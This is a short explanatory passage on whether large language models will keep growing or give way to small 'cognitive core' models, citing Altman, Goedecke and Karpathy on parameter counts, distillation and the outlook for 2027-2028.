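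Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the race for more parameters resembled the old race for faster processor clocks, which reached a dead end. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* says this correctly predicted the smaller models of 2024. The prediction was right about the next two years, but OpenAI then released the very large GPT-4.5, and its models of 2026 are probably larger than GPT-4. Altman has since called a tiny reasoning model with access to many tools an ideal. He gave no date for it and did not say it would beat a larger model with the same tools.

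Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, takes the idea of a small cognitive core seriously but notes that larger models are generally better, and that companies have mostly built small models by distilling large ones. A cognitive core could take over much of the everyday work people now give to large models and still never lead a ranking. For it to lead in 2027 or 2028, knowledge and size would have to stop helping with the hardest tasks, and neither Karpathy nor Altman has predicted that for those years.
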